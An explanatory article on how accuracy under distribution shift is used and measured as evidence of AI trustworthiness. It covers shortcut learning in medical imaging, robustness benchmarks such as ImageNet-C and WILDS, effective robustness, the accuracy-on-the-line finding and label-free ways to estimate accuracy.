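# Measuring the trustworthiness of AI under distribution shift: what accuracy shows and what it misses

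## What do accuracy, distribution shift and trustworthiness mean?

In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Such shifts are common, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner, a disease becomes rarer, or a user asks a language model about events later than its training data. Models often make more mistakes after a shift, and researchers have come to treat accuracy on shifted data as evidence that people can rely on a system. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how researchers define their terms, and "trustworthiness" has no agreed definition.

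### Accuracy and the assumption behind it

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a model's output matches the answer marked as correct, so 90 matches in 100 cases give an accuracy of 90%. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, uses an international definition of accuracy as closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true". In medicine, the accepted value may be a laboratory result or only one radiologist's opinion.

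Developers usually divide their labelled data into a training set, which fixes the model's parameters, a validation set for tuning, and a test set that they use only at the end. Accuracy on the test set is a fair estimate of accuracy in use if both sets of cases come from the same source. Kilim, Olar and colleagues (2022), in *Physical imaging parameter variation drives domain shift*, give the usual form of this assumption, which they call oversimplified: training and test data are independent and identically distributed. Each case, in other words, is a separate draw from one and the same distribution. With X for the input and Y for the answer, the assumption is

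P_train(X, Y) = P_use(X, Y).

Data from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). Failure on OOD data differs from overfitting, where a model memorises incidental details of its training examples and fails even on new cases from the same source. A model can pass every check for overfitting and still do badly at a hospital that didn't supply its training data.

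Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 3,807 chest X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana, of which 39 showed pneumonia. A program that always answered "no pneumonia" would be right on 99% of them. Medical studies therefore often report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Zech and colleagues' best network had an AUC of 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays, but its accuracy was only 23.8% because they had set its threshold low enough to catch at least 95% of the pneumonia cases.

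### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and answers factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y),

where the vertical bar means "given". Most named kinds of shift are changes in one of these factors. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, worked out what each looks like in a hospital.

**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. Suppose a team trains a prostate MRI model mostly on younger patients, and a clinic with a different age mix adopts it. Prostates vary in size and appearance with age, so the clinic's images differ from the training images, but the correct reading of any given image stays the same. This is the mildest kind of shift. Castro and colleagues point out that a rule learned in one population remains valid in the other if the model is flexible enough and the training data cover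 the kinds of patient it will be used on.

**Label shift** is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same, as when a disease is more common at one site but looks the same everywhere. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 masses in the test data from Duke were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a third dataset. (Patients at these sites also differed in age, so this was not pure label shift.) Suppose a classifier correctly identified 90% of malignant masses and 80% of benign ones at any site. Its accuracy would barely change, from 85% with Duke's proportions to 83% with Emory's, but the share of its "malignant" predictions that were correct would fall from 79% to 62%.

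**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y | X), meaning that the same image would get a different label. Two centres may use different grading scales, or one may rely on senior radiologists and the other on trainees. In the pneumonia study, films from Mount Sinai hospital in New York were labelled positive if the radiologist's report explicitly mentioned the disease as a possibility, a looser rule than the other sites used. Accuracy can drop even though the model gives each image the same output as before, and the only remedy may be to relabel the data.

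In a **subpopulation shift**, the groups in the data stay the same but their proportions change. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* describes a simulation in which the new data contained only images from patients with additional illnesses, and performance in that group dropped considerably. A model that is 95% accurate on a group making up 90% of patients, and 60% accurate on the rest, is 91.5% accurate overall. In a clinic where the two groups are equally large, its overall accuracy is 77.5%.

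Shifts usually occur together. If the prostate team had used a high-resolution 3-tesla scanner and the clinic used a 1.5-tesla machine, images of the same anatomy would also differ, which Castro and colleagues call acquisition shift. They warn that when image quality and patient population vary together, a model may learn to predict cancer from image quality itself.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but isn't part of the task. The pneumonia study is a clear example. Zech and colleagues trained a convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier, to detect pneumonia, using pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) clinical centre. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays. Oddly, the pooled AUC was also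 far higher than the network's AUC within either institution, which was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

The hospitals' different pneumonia rates could explain the extra performance. A pneumonia label appeared on 34.2% of films from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the NIH, so nine in ten positive films in the pool came from Mount Sinai and four in five negative films came from the NIH. Ranking films by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. The hospital was also easy to detect from the image. A separate network, which the team trained only to identify the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of films from each hospital. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

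This does not prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital, but a further experiment comes close. The team assembled cohorts of 10,000 patients from each institution, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the two. When both institutions had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on the familiar institutions and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUCs were 0.899 and 0.641, respectively. Making the hospital more informative therefore raised the ID score and lowered the OOD score. The Indiana figures rest on only 39 positive cases and have wide confidence intervals, though reversing the imbalance gave a similar result.

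Models for detecting COVID-19 followed the same pattern. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found high accuracy on X-rays from sources used in training and poor accuracy on X-rays from other sources. They attribute the gap to features such as the X-ray machine or the patient's position in it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

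Trust is an attitude that people have. Trustworthiness consists of the properties that justify relying on a system for a given use. People can easily trust a system that isn't trustworthy, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) showed in *Why Should I Trust You?* with a deliberately bad classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it in effect learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted it to work in the real world. After the students saw which parts of each image had driven the prediction, three trusted it, although the classifier had not changed.

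Researchers disagree about what would have made it trustworthy. One answer is agreement with the training data. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, started from the observation that a classifier's own confidence is often poorly calibrated, meaning that it does not match the share of answers that are correct. Their alternative, the trust score, ignores that confidence. It first removes outliers from the training examples of each class, and then compares two distances from the new case:

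trust score = (distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one) / (distance to the predicted class).

If a new image lies 2 units from the training wolves and 6 from the training huskies, labeling it "wolf" scores 3 and labeling it "husky" scores one third. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the data, a label with a high score probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class. They note that where even this ideal classifier often errs, a high score does not guarantee a correct answer, so the score detects unreasonable decisions rather than wrong ones.

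De Bie, Lucic and Haned (2021), in *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor*, extended the definition to models that predict a number, such as a shop's sales. Their score falls as the new case gets further from its nearest neighbours in the training data, and as the prediction gets further from those neighbours' true values. They distinguish trustworthiness in this sense from correctness, which nobody can check without the true answer. Over 13 datasets and nine model set-ups, the average correlation between score and error was −0.56, so the two were related, but only loosely. Trustworthiness is still used in this sense, for instance in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025).

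However, a prediction can agree with the training data because both contain the same shortcut. A husky in snow resembles the training images of wolves, at least if the distance measure includes the background, so the prediction "wolf" would score well. Ribeiro and colleagues think it should score badly, because they care whether a prediction rests on acceptable factors. To make this exact in one simulation, they marked a random quarter of the input features as unacceptable, deleted those features from each case, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it changed.

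They also gave an example from real data. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts, partly by using words such as "Posting" from the message headers. A second version, trained without many of these words, reached 88.6%. On web pages about the same two subjects, however, the original scored 57.3% and the second version 69.0%. This definition can exclude a model that agrees with the training data but relies on unacceptable factors. To apply it, someone has to decide which factors are acceptable, and the explanation of each prediction must be faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the output.

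Standards bodies take a broader view and list properties of whole systems. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST is now revising, names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

Accuracy and robustness (the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances) both fall under the first item, which NIST treats as necessary for trustworthiness and as the base for the other characteristics. An inaccurate system is therefore not trustworthy, but an accurate system that is opaque is also undesirable. The characteristics can conflict. For example, protecting privacy may reduce accuracy when data are sparse. The framework leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment in each setting, which is sensible for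 an organisation managing its risks but does little to help someone rank two models.

### Why accuracy under shift became the stand-in

Accuracy on a second dataset does allow such a ranking, and it puts very different systems on one scale. It requires only labelled examples and the model's outputs, not access to the training data or the model's internals. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, examined more than 50 biomedical models and found that the most common evidence of robustness was consistent performance across several datasets, which 33.3% of the models relied on. Only 9.8% had been evaluated on data from external sites and 5.9% on shifted data, while 31.4% had no robustness assessment at all. Outside medicine, organisations short of time or resources increasingly use automated benchmarks to decide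 what to buy and deploy, according to draft NIST guidance that Smith (2026) reports on in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. The draft describes benchmarks as best suited to structured, verifiable and stable tasks.

New data exposed faults in the newsgroup classifier and the pneumonia network that ordinary test sets had concealed. A fall in accuracy under shift is therefore good evidence of a fault, but steady accuracy is weaker evidence that a model is sound. Xian and colleagues call consistent performance a "convenient proxy", because testers seldom know how their datasets relate to one another, and two datasets may share the same flaw. Zech and colleagues describe how this could happen with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, so many positive X-rays show one, and a network might learn to detect tubes. It could then do well at any hospital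 with the same practice but miss untreated patients in the emergency department.

### Shift when the training data are only partly known

All of this assumes that somebody can compare the new data with the old. For foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include today's language models, that is often impossible. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, propose a definition that starts from how developers build such models. Training runs in stages: pretraining on a vast body of text, then fine-tuning on instructions paired with answers, then further training on data such as human preferences. Each stage k has its own distribution, and an input x is OOD for that stage if it is sufficiently improbable there, for example if

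p_k(x) < τ_k

for some threshold τ_k. It is OOD for the model if this holds for any stage that matters to the task. A coding request in an unusual format may be familiar from pretraining and foreign to the instruction data. If the model then fails, it has failed to follow an instruction, and more knowledge of programming would not help.

This definition is clearer than talk of "the" training distribution, but it leaves many cases unsettled. Wang and colleagues do not specify the threshold or exactly what "improbable" means, and they acknowledge that pretraining data are frequently undisclosed or only partly documented, so an outside tester cannot compute p_k(x). A good score on a new test may show that the model generalises, or that its training text included the same questions. Real requests can also shift in several respects at once, as when a clinician asks about a new drug for an unfamiliar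 group of patients, and nobody can list all such combinations in advance. Testers who need to be sure of a shift have to use material that is safely outside the training data, such as private documents or facts that postdate pretraining, or write their own.

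## How is accuracy under distribution shift measured?

Testers measure accuracy under shift by scoring one trained model on an ID test set and an OOD test set. The meaning of the two scores, acc_ID and acc_OOD, depends on how testers obtain the OOD set and combine the scores.

### Making a shifted test set

The method that takes the least work is to corrupt images that already have labels. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) started with the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost ten years. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including sensor noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 75 corrupted versions of each image. The corruptions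 don't change which object is in the image, so the original labels still apply, and the testers know exactly what changed. They discourage training on these corruptions because the benchmark should measure how well a network handles corruptions that weren't in its training data.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to build a new test set that matched ImageNet's validation set by repeating the original procedure. They searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from a similar period and hired online workers to check them under the original instructions. Every model they tested did worse on the 10,000 new images, known as ImageNetV2. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

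To find the cause, they split the change in error into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

Here L is the error rate, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the distributions behind them. The first part is overfitting to the old test set, which developers had used for years to tune their models. If this had caused the drop, newer models should have lost more accuracy than older ones, but they lost slightly less. The last part is chance, which for 10,000 images is about one percentage point either way. That leaves the middle part, a real difference between the two distributions. When the team kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level, so the choice of which valid photographs to keep changed accuracy by more than ten points.

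Testers can also use shifts that have already occurred. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brings together ten datasets that record the origin of each case, such as the hospital, camera or year. In one, a model learns to find tumours in tissue from some hospitals and is tested on tissue from another. In a second, the training photographs come from more than 200 automatic wildlife cameras and the test photographs from other cameras. In a third, a model learns to classify land use from satellite images taken before 2013 and is tested on images from 2016 or later. These shifts are more realistic than artificial fog, but several things usually change together, so it is harder to tell what caused a drop in accuracy.

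These benchmarks are several years old and suit models that learn from one known dataset. Image researchers have continued to use them. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), for example, reports results on both ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2. Language models need other tests because their training text may cover much of the web. One method is to keep the task and change the style, such as by rewriting modern film reviews in Shakespearean English, although the training text probably includes Shakespeare too. Another is to ask about events after the training cutoff, the date at which the training text ends. RealTime QA, a dataset that regularly adds questions about the news, is suitable for this.

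Tests of accuracy under distribution shift are not yet routine. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared the published reports on eight models or model families, including Qwen3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found no evaluation of out-of-distribution robustness in any of them.

### Averages, worst groups and corruption error

Mean OOD accuracy is the share of correct answers over the whole shifted set. It can hide large differences within the set. In the satellite task, a model classified 55.3% of images from the Americas correctly but only 32.8% of those from Africa, a region with far fewer images in the data. Koh and colleagues therefore score this task by worst-group accuracy,

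acc_worst = min_g acc_g,

where acc_g is the accuracy in group g. The model's score is 32.8%, and it can rise only if accuracy in Africa rises. They generally use the mean for tests at new sites, and the worst group where a model has met every group in training but some of them rarely. For product reviews, which come from thousands of people, they use a softer version: the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers.

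Corruption error, the measure that Hendrycks and Dietterich designed for ImageNet-C, corrects for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. For a network f and a corruption c, it adds up the error rates E at the five severities s and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE_c(f) = Σ_s E_s,c(f) / Σ_s E_s,c(AlexNet).

Suppose a new network's error rates at the five levels of fog are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%, and AlexNet's are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The new network's corruption error for fog is the sum of its error rates divided by the sum of AlexNet's, 250/350, or 71%. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE). Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, scored 76.7%.

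The new network may do better in fog only because it does better everywhere. Relative corruption error accounts for this by subtracting the error on clean images from each term. If the clean error rates are 24% for the new network and 44% for AlexNet, the new network's total becomes 250 − 5 × 24 = 130, and AlexNet's becomes 350 − 5 × 44 = 130. The relative corruption error is 100%, meaning that fog raises both networks' error rates by the same average amount. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real networks. Errors on corrupted images fell considerably from AlexNet to ResNet, but relative robustness hardly changed.

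Published figures can be compared only if they use the same measure. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* reports the plain mean accuracy over 19 corruptions, so its ImageNet-C scores are not comparable with an mCE over 15.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, corrected for general ability in another way. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Because models with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too, a good OOD score may only show that a model is good in general. They therefore fitted a baseline β to 78 standard models, which gives the OOD accuracy to expect at each level of ID accuracy. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model exceeds it:

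ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)).

Their baseline is a straight line fitted after converting each accuracy p to log(p / (1 − p)), a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For ImageNetV2, a line through the plain percentages also fits well. Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNetV2 was about 1.11 times accuracy on the original test set minus 20.2 points, which predicts 71.8% for their best model. It scored 72.2%, so its effective robustness on this baseline was 0.4 points, which is within sampling error.

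The measures can rank the same two models differently. Suppose model A scores 90% on familiar data and 72% on shifted data, while model B scores 80% and 68%. Based on their accuracy on familiar data, the baseline predicts that A will score 74% on shifted data and B will score 62%. A is more accurate on shifted data, but it falls 2 points below its predicted score, while B exceeds its own by 6 points.

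| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| OOD accuracy | 72% | 68% |
| Ratio of OOD to ID accuracy | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| OOD accuracy predicted by the baseline | 74% | 62% |
| Effective robustness | −2 points | +6 points |

A clinic choosing between these models should normally take A if its patients resemble the shifted set, because A makes four fewer mistakes per hundred cases. B's accuracy dropped less in falling to 68%, but the smaller drop doesn't help those patients. The clinic might decide differently if it cannot accept poor results for any one group. If A is right for 84% of one half of the patients and 60% of the other, while B is right for 70% and 66%, then B has the better worst-group accuracy.

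The ratio is useful for estimating OOD accuracy from ID accuracy when nobody has tested the model on the new data. If an update raised B's ID accuracy to 84% and the ratio stayed at 0.85, its OOD accuracy would be about 71%. The ratio may change, however. It is also a poor way to rank models because it favours those with low ID accuracy. A model that guesses at random among ten equally common classes scores 10% on both sets, which gives it a perfect ratio of 1.

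Effective robustness is mainly useful to researchers who want to know whether a training method adds anything beyond general accuracy. B's method apparently does, and applying it to a stronger network might produce a better model than A. To check whether a method helps, Taori and colleagues also compute relative robustness, the model's OOD accuracy with the method minus its OOD accuracy without it.

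Effective robustness can be positive when relative robustness is negative. One test scores a classifier on the frame it handles worst among video frames that look nearly identical to people. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool a classifier) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, but their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points among ResNet-50 models. The training had lowered accuracy on the shifted frames. Effective robustness was positive only because accuracy on the ordinary frames had also fallen, which lowered the baseline.

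### Sampling error, wrong labels and the choice of shifts

All of these scores are estimates from a limited number of cases. For accuracy p on n independent cases, a 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n).

Model A's 72% is uncertain by about 9 points either way with 100 test cases, 3 points with 1,000 and 1 point with 10,000. With 100 cases, its four-point lead over B would be weak evidence that A is better. Worst-group accuracy is even less reliable because it is the lowest of several uncertain numbers. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of 20 groups, and each group has 50 test cases, the lowest observed accuracy will typically be around 70% just by chance.

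The formula also doesn't account for the choice of sites. The tumour data in WILDS contain 455,954 small images from only five hospitals. An accuracy score from one new hospital can be very precise and still poorly predict accuracy at another.

Wrong labels can make measured accuracy drop even when true accuracy hasn't. Suppose a model identifies 80% of images correctly in both test sets, but 2% of the labels are wrong in the old set and 10% in the new one. If the model never repeats a wrong label, its measured accuracies are 78.4% and 72%. ImageNet's validation set contained labeling errors, and a later version, ImageNet-ReaL, corrects some of them and allows several labels per image. Taori and colleagues restricted their natural shifts to test sets that people had reviewed thoroughly. They also cite an experiment in which humans did about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so bad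 labels are unlikely to explain the drop in model accuracy between those two.

The choice of shifts probably matters most, and confidence intervals don't reflect it. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones, so a good ImageNet-C score doesn't show that a model will stay accurate on images from a new camera. Koh and colleagues excluded shifts from WILDS that didn't substantially lower performance, so the average drop in WILDS is not an estimate of the drop to expect from a typical shift.

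Another test set, ImageNet-A, consists entirely of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, and accuracy rises steeply among stronger models, so Taori and colleagues had to fit its baseline in two pieces.

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the world, but their mean corruption error (mCE) weights all 15 corruptions equally. The appropriate weights depend on the application, since fog matters more for a self-driving car than for a hospital scanner. Researchers also disagree about which test sets are shifted. Taori and colleagues treat ImageNetV2 as a natural distribution shift, while *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* lists it as in-distribution.

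### Recent news as a test of reasoning models

In a June 2026 report, Kini and colleagues audited reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. They compared ten reasoning models with five ordinary instruction-following models, all with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. The audit covers six aspects of trustworthiness, including out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness.

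To measure accuracy under distribution shift, Kini and colleagues used two groups of questions from RealTime QA. The first dates from 2023, within every model's training period, and the second from August to December 2025, after every model's cutoff. They prompted the models to give only the exact answer, and counted exact matches with the reference answer, longer responses that contained it, and refusals.

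A good model on this test answers the 2023 questions and declines to answer the 2025 ones. Accuracy alone can't measure this, because a correct answer about an event after the model's cutoff must be a guess or an inference. For example, one 2025 question was which illness could be more severe in the US that year because of a new virus variant and low vaccination rates, and a model could reasonably guess flu. The audit's summary chart defines OOD robustness as accuracy on the 2023 questions, which the audit itself describes as familiar, so the headline score doesn't measure performance under a shift in time.

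Exact matching also makes the score sensitive to format. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model, gave the exact answer to 10.99% of the 2023 questions and a longer response containing the answer to 8.61%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model of the same size, the figures were 2.45% and 18.19%. The two counts appear not to overlap, since the second is sometimes smaller. The reasoning model scored 8.5 points lower on exact matches but one point higher on the two counts combined (20.6% against 19.6%), so much of its apparent loss may come from failing to keep answers short.

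None of the three models trained on written-out examples of reasoning gave an exact answer in either period. On average they refused 73.6% of the 2023 questions and 77.4% of the 2025 ones, so they barely distinguished between what they could and couldn't know.

Some of the audit's comparisons also average over different sets of models. It reports that accuracy on the 2025 questions was 5.22% for ordinary models and 3.77% for those trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs. The first figure covers all five ordinary models, including the larger ones, and the second only three small models. The ordinary counterparts of those three average 3.33%, so accuracy was slightly higher after reinforcement learning. The percentages imply about 230 questions, so either difference amounts to only a few answers per model.

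Four of the reasoning models were distilled, meaning they were trained on the outputs of a stronger model. All four refused fewer of the 2025 questions than their ordinary counterparts, averaging 8.2% against 26.7%. They were more likely to answer questions about events that could not have been in their training data, and an accuracy score doesn't measure that difference.

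## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on shifted data?

Hospitals and companies often have to choose a model before they have labelled data from the place where they will use it, but they usually know its accuracy on familiar data. On many image benchmarks, this accuracy predicts accuracy on shifted data very well, and researchers have found ways to estimate the shifted accuracy from unlabelled examples. These predictions depend on assumptions that fail for some shifts. A test set's average can also hide large groups of cases in which models that are more accurate on familiar data are less accurate on shifted data.

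### Accuracy on the line

Older theory gave only loose predictions. It limits the difference between the two accuracies to some distance d between the old distribution D and the new one D′:

|acc_ID − acc_OOD| ≤ d(D, D′).

If the distance is 0.3, a model with 90% ID accuracy could have an OOD accuracy anywhere from 60% to 100%.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a much tighter relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. They trained more than 3,000 models, from modern neural networks to older methods such as logistic regression, nearest neighbours and random forests, and scored each on ID and OOD test sets. The shifts included remade test sets such as ImageNetV2, artificial changes such as fog, and the satellite and wildlife tasks from WILDS. For each shift, they plotted every model as a point, with ID accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other.

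Before fitting a line to the points, they rescaled both axes with the probit transform, Φ⁻¹. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this, turning a probability back into a value of z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. Plain accuracy stops at 100%, so a straight line in percentages can only hold over a limited range. The probit scale has no upper or lower limit, and the points fit a line much better on it:

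Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = a · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + b.

Suppose the slope a is 1 and the intercept b is −0.5. A model with 90% ID accuracy has a probit value of 1.28. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.78, which converts back to an OOD accuracy of about 78%. For a model with 80% ID accuracy, the probit value falls from 0.84 to 0.34, which converts to about 63%. The stronger model loses 12 percentage points and the weaker one 17, although both move the same distance on the probit scale. A team that requires 90% OOD accuracy would need a model with about 96% ID accuracy.

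The line often fit almost perfectly. R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for 219 models on ImageNetV2, 0.984 for 162 models on the satellite images, and 0.990 for 790 models on foggy versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Training a model for longer, changing its settings or giving it more data from the same source only moved it along the line.

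Where such a line holds, choosing a model is easy, because the one with the best ID accuracy should also have the best OOD accuracy. The line is also the baseline for measuring effective robustness.

### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues derive a line of this kind in a simple artificial setting. There are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean y·μ and standard deviation σ. After the shift, the mean and the standard deviation become

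μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ,

where Δ is a random direction. The constant α rescales the useful signal, β sets the size of a random displacement, and γ rescales the noise.

A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x. Its ID accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖), so the probit of its accuracy is simply the ratio of signal to noise along the direction it uses. Substituting the shifted values gives

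Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

The last term depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the random direction. When d is large, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so this term is small, on the order of 1/√d. All linear classifiers therefore fall close to one line with slope α/γ. If the signal shrinks to 70% and the noise stays the same, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy should have about 82% OOD accuracy.

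The derivation requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to what the models have learned. An adversary who knows the weights can pick a direction that hurts some models much more than others, so that the models no longer fall on a line. Extra training data may also contain information about the shift and lift a model above the line. Miller and colleagues present the theory as a starting point. It only partly matches real images, because its line has no intercept and the lines researchers fit to real benchmarks usually have one.

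### Where the line breaks

The clearest exception is the WILDS task of finding tumours in tissue from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar data had accuracies on the new hospital's data ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained after each model's accuracy was averaged over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation (randomly altering the training images) reduced it but didn't remove it. A hospital that chose among these models by accuracy on familiar data alone could have picked one that didn't work on its own images.

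Random pixel noise also weakened the linear trend, and the theory helped to explain why. In the artificial setting, a line appears if the shift leaves the pattern of correlations between features unchanged apart from its overall scale. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, but ordinary Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently. The team therefore compared ordinary noise with noise that had the same correlations as CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 with ordinary noise and 0.93 with matched noise.

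On the satellite task, models pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch, but on the wildlife photographs they followed a different line. ImageNet models tested on CIFAR-10 without being trained on it also followed a separate line, with a smaller gap between the two accuracies. A line fitted to one group of models may therefore give poor predictions for models trained differently.

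### Estimating accuracy without labels

Fitting the line requires labelled examples from the new setting, which a buyer usually lacks. Unlabelled examples are much easier to obtain, and researchers have proposed several ways to use them.

One is to measure how often models agree with each other. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested hundreds of neural networks on more than 20 benchmarks. For two networks h and h′, agreement is the share of inputs on which they give the same answer:

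Agr(h, h′) = share of inputs x with h(x) = h′(x).

A tester can measure how often two networks make the same prediction, called their agreement, without knowing the correct answers. When networks' in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy lay on a line, ID and OOD agreement between pairs of networks did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. A tester can therefore fit a line to agreement and use it to estimate a network's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy.

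For ImageNetV2, the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274, compared with 0.946 and −0.309 for the accuracy line. For a network with 80% ID accuracy, the agreement line would overestimate OOD accuracy by two points, giving 70.7% instead of the accuracy line's 68.7%. Baek and colleagues report average errors of at most two points on datasets where the pattern holds.

The method assumes that a shift changes agreement and accuracy in the same way. This need not hold, since two networks can agree on a wrong answer, and the slopes and intercepts of the two lines matched only for neural networks. A tester can get some warning of failure, without any new labels, by checking whether agreement follows a line. On the tumour task, neither agreement nor accuracy did (R² was 0.23 for agreement and 0.26 for accuracy).

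A second method needs only one model. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a threshold on the model's confidence. They choose the threshold t on labelled ID data so that the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate:

share of ID cases with confidence < t = ID error rate.

The tester then estimates OOD error as the share of new cases that fall below the same threshold. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 familiar cases right, the tester sets t so that 100 of the 1,000 fall below it. If 250 of 1,000 new cases fall below t, the estimated OOD accuracy is 75%. This is an estimate of overall accuracy, so the cases below the threshold don't all have to be wrong. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones.

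The estimate assumes that the share of predictions above the confidence threshold still matches the classifier's accuracy after the shift. A classifier that has learned to identify wolves by the snow around them could be just as confident about a husky in snow as about a wolf. Its confidence would then stay above the threshold while its accuracy fell sharply, and the estimate would be far too high.

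Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, aim for a cautious limit instead of a best guess. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original model on familiar data and to disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. The disagreement discrepancy is the difference between the two rates of disagreement:

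Δ(h, h′) = disagreement_OOD(h, h′) − disagreement_ID(h, h′).

If the critic's answers were the true labels, this would be exactly how much the model's error rises after the shift. Adding it to the ID error therefore gives an upper limit on OOD error:

error_OOD(h) ≤ error_ID(h) + Δ(h, h′) + allowance for sampling error.

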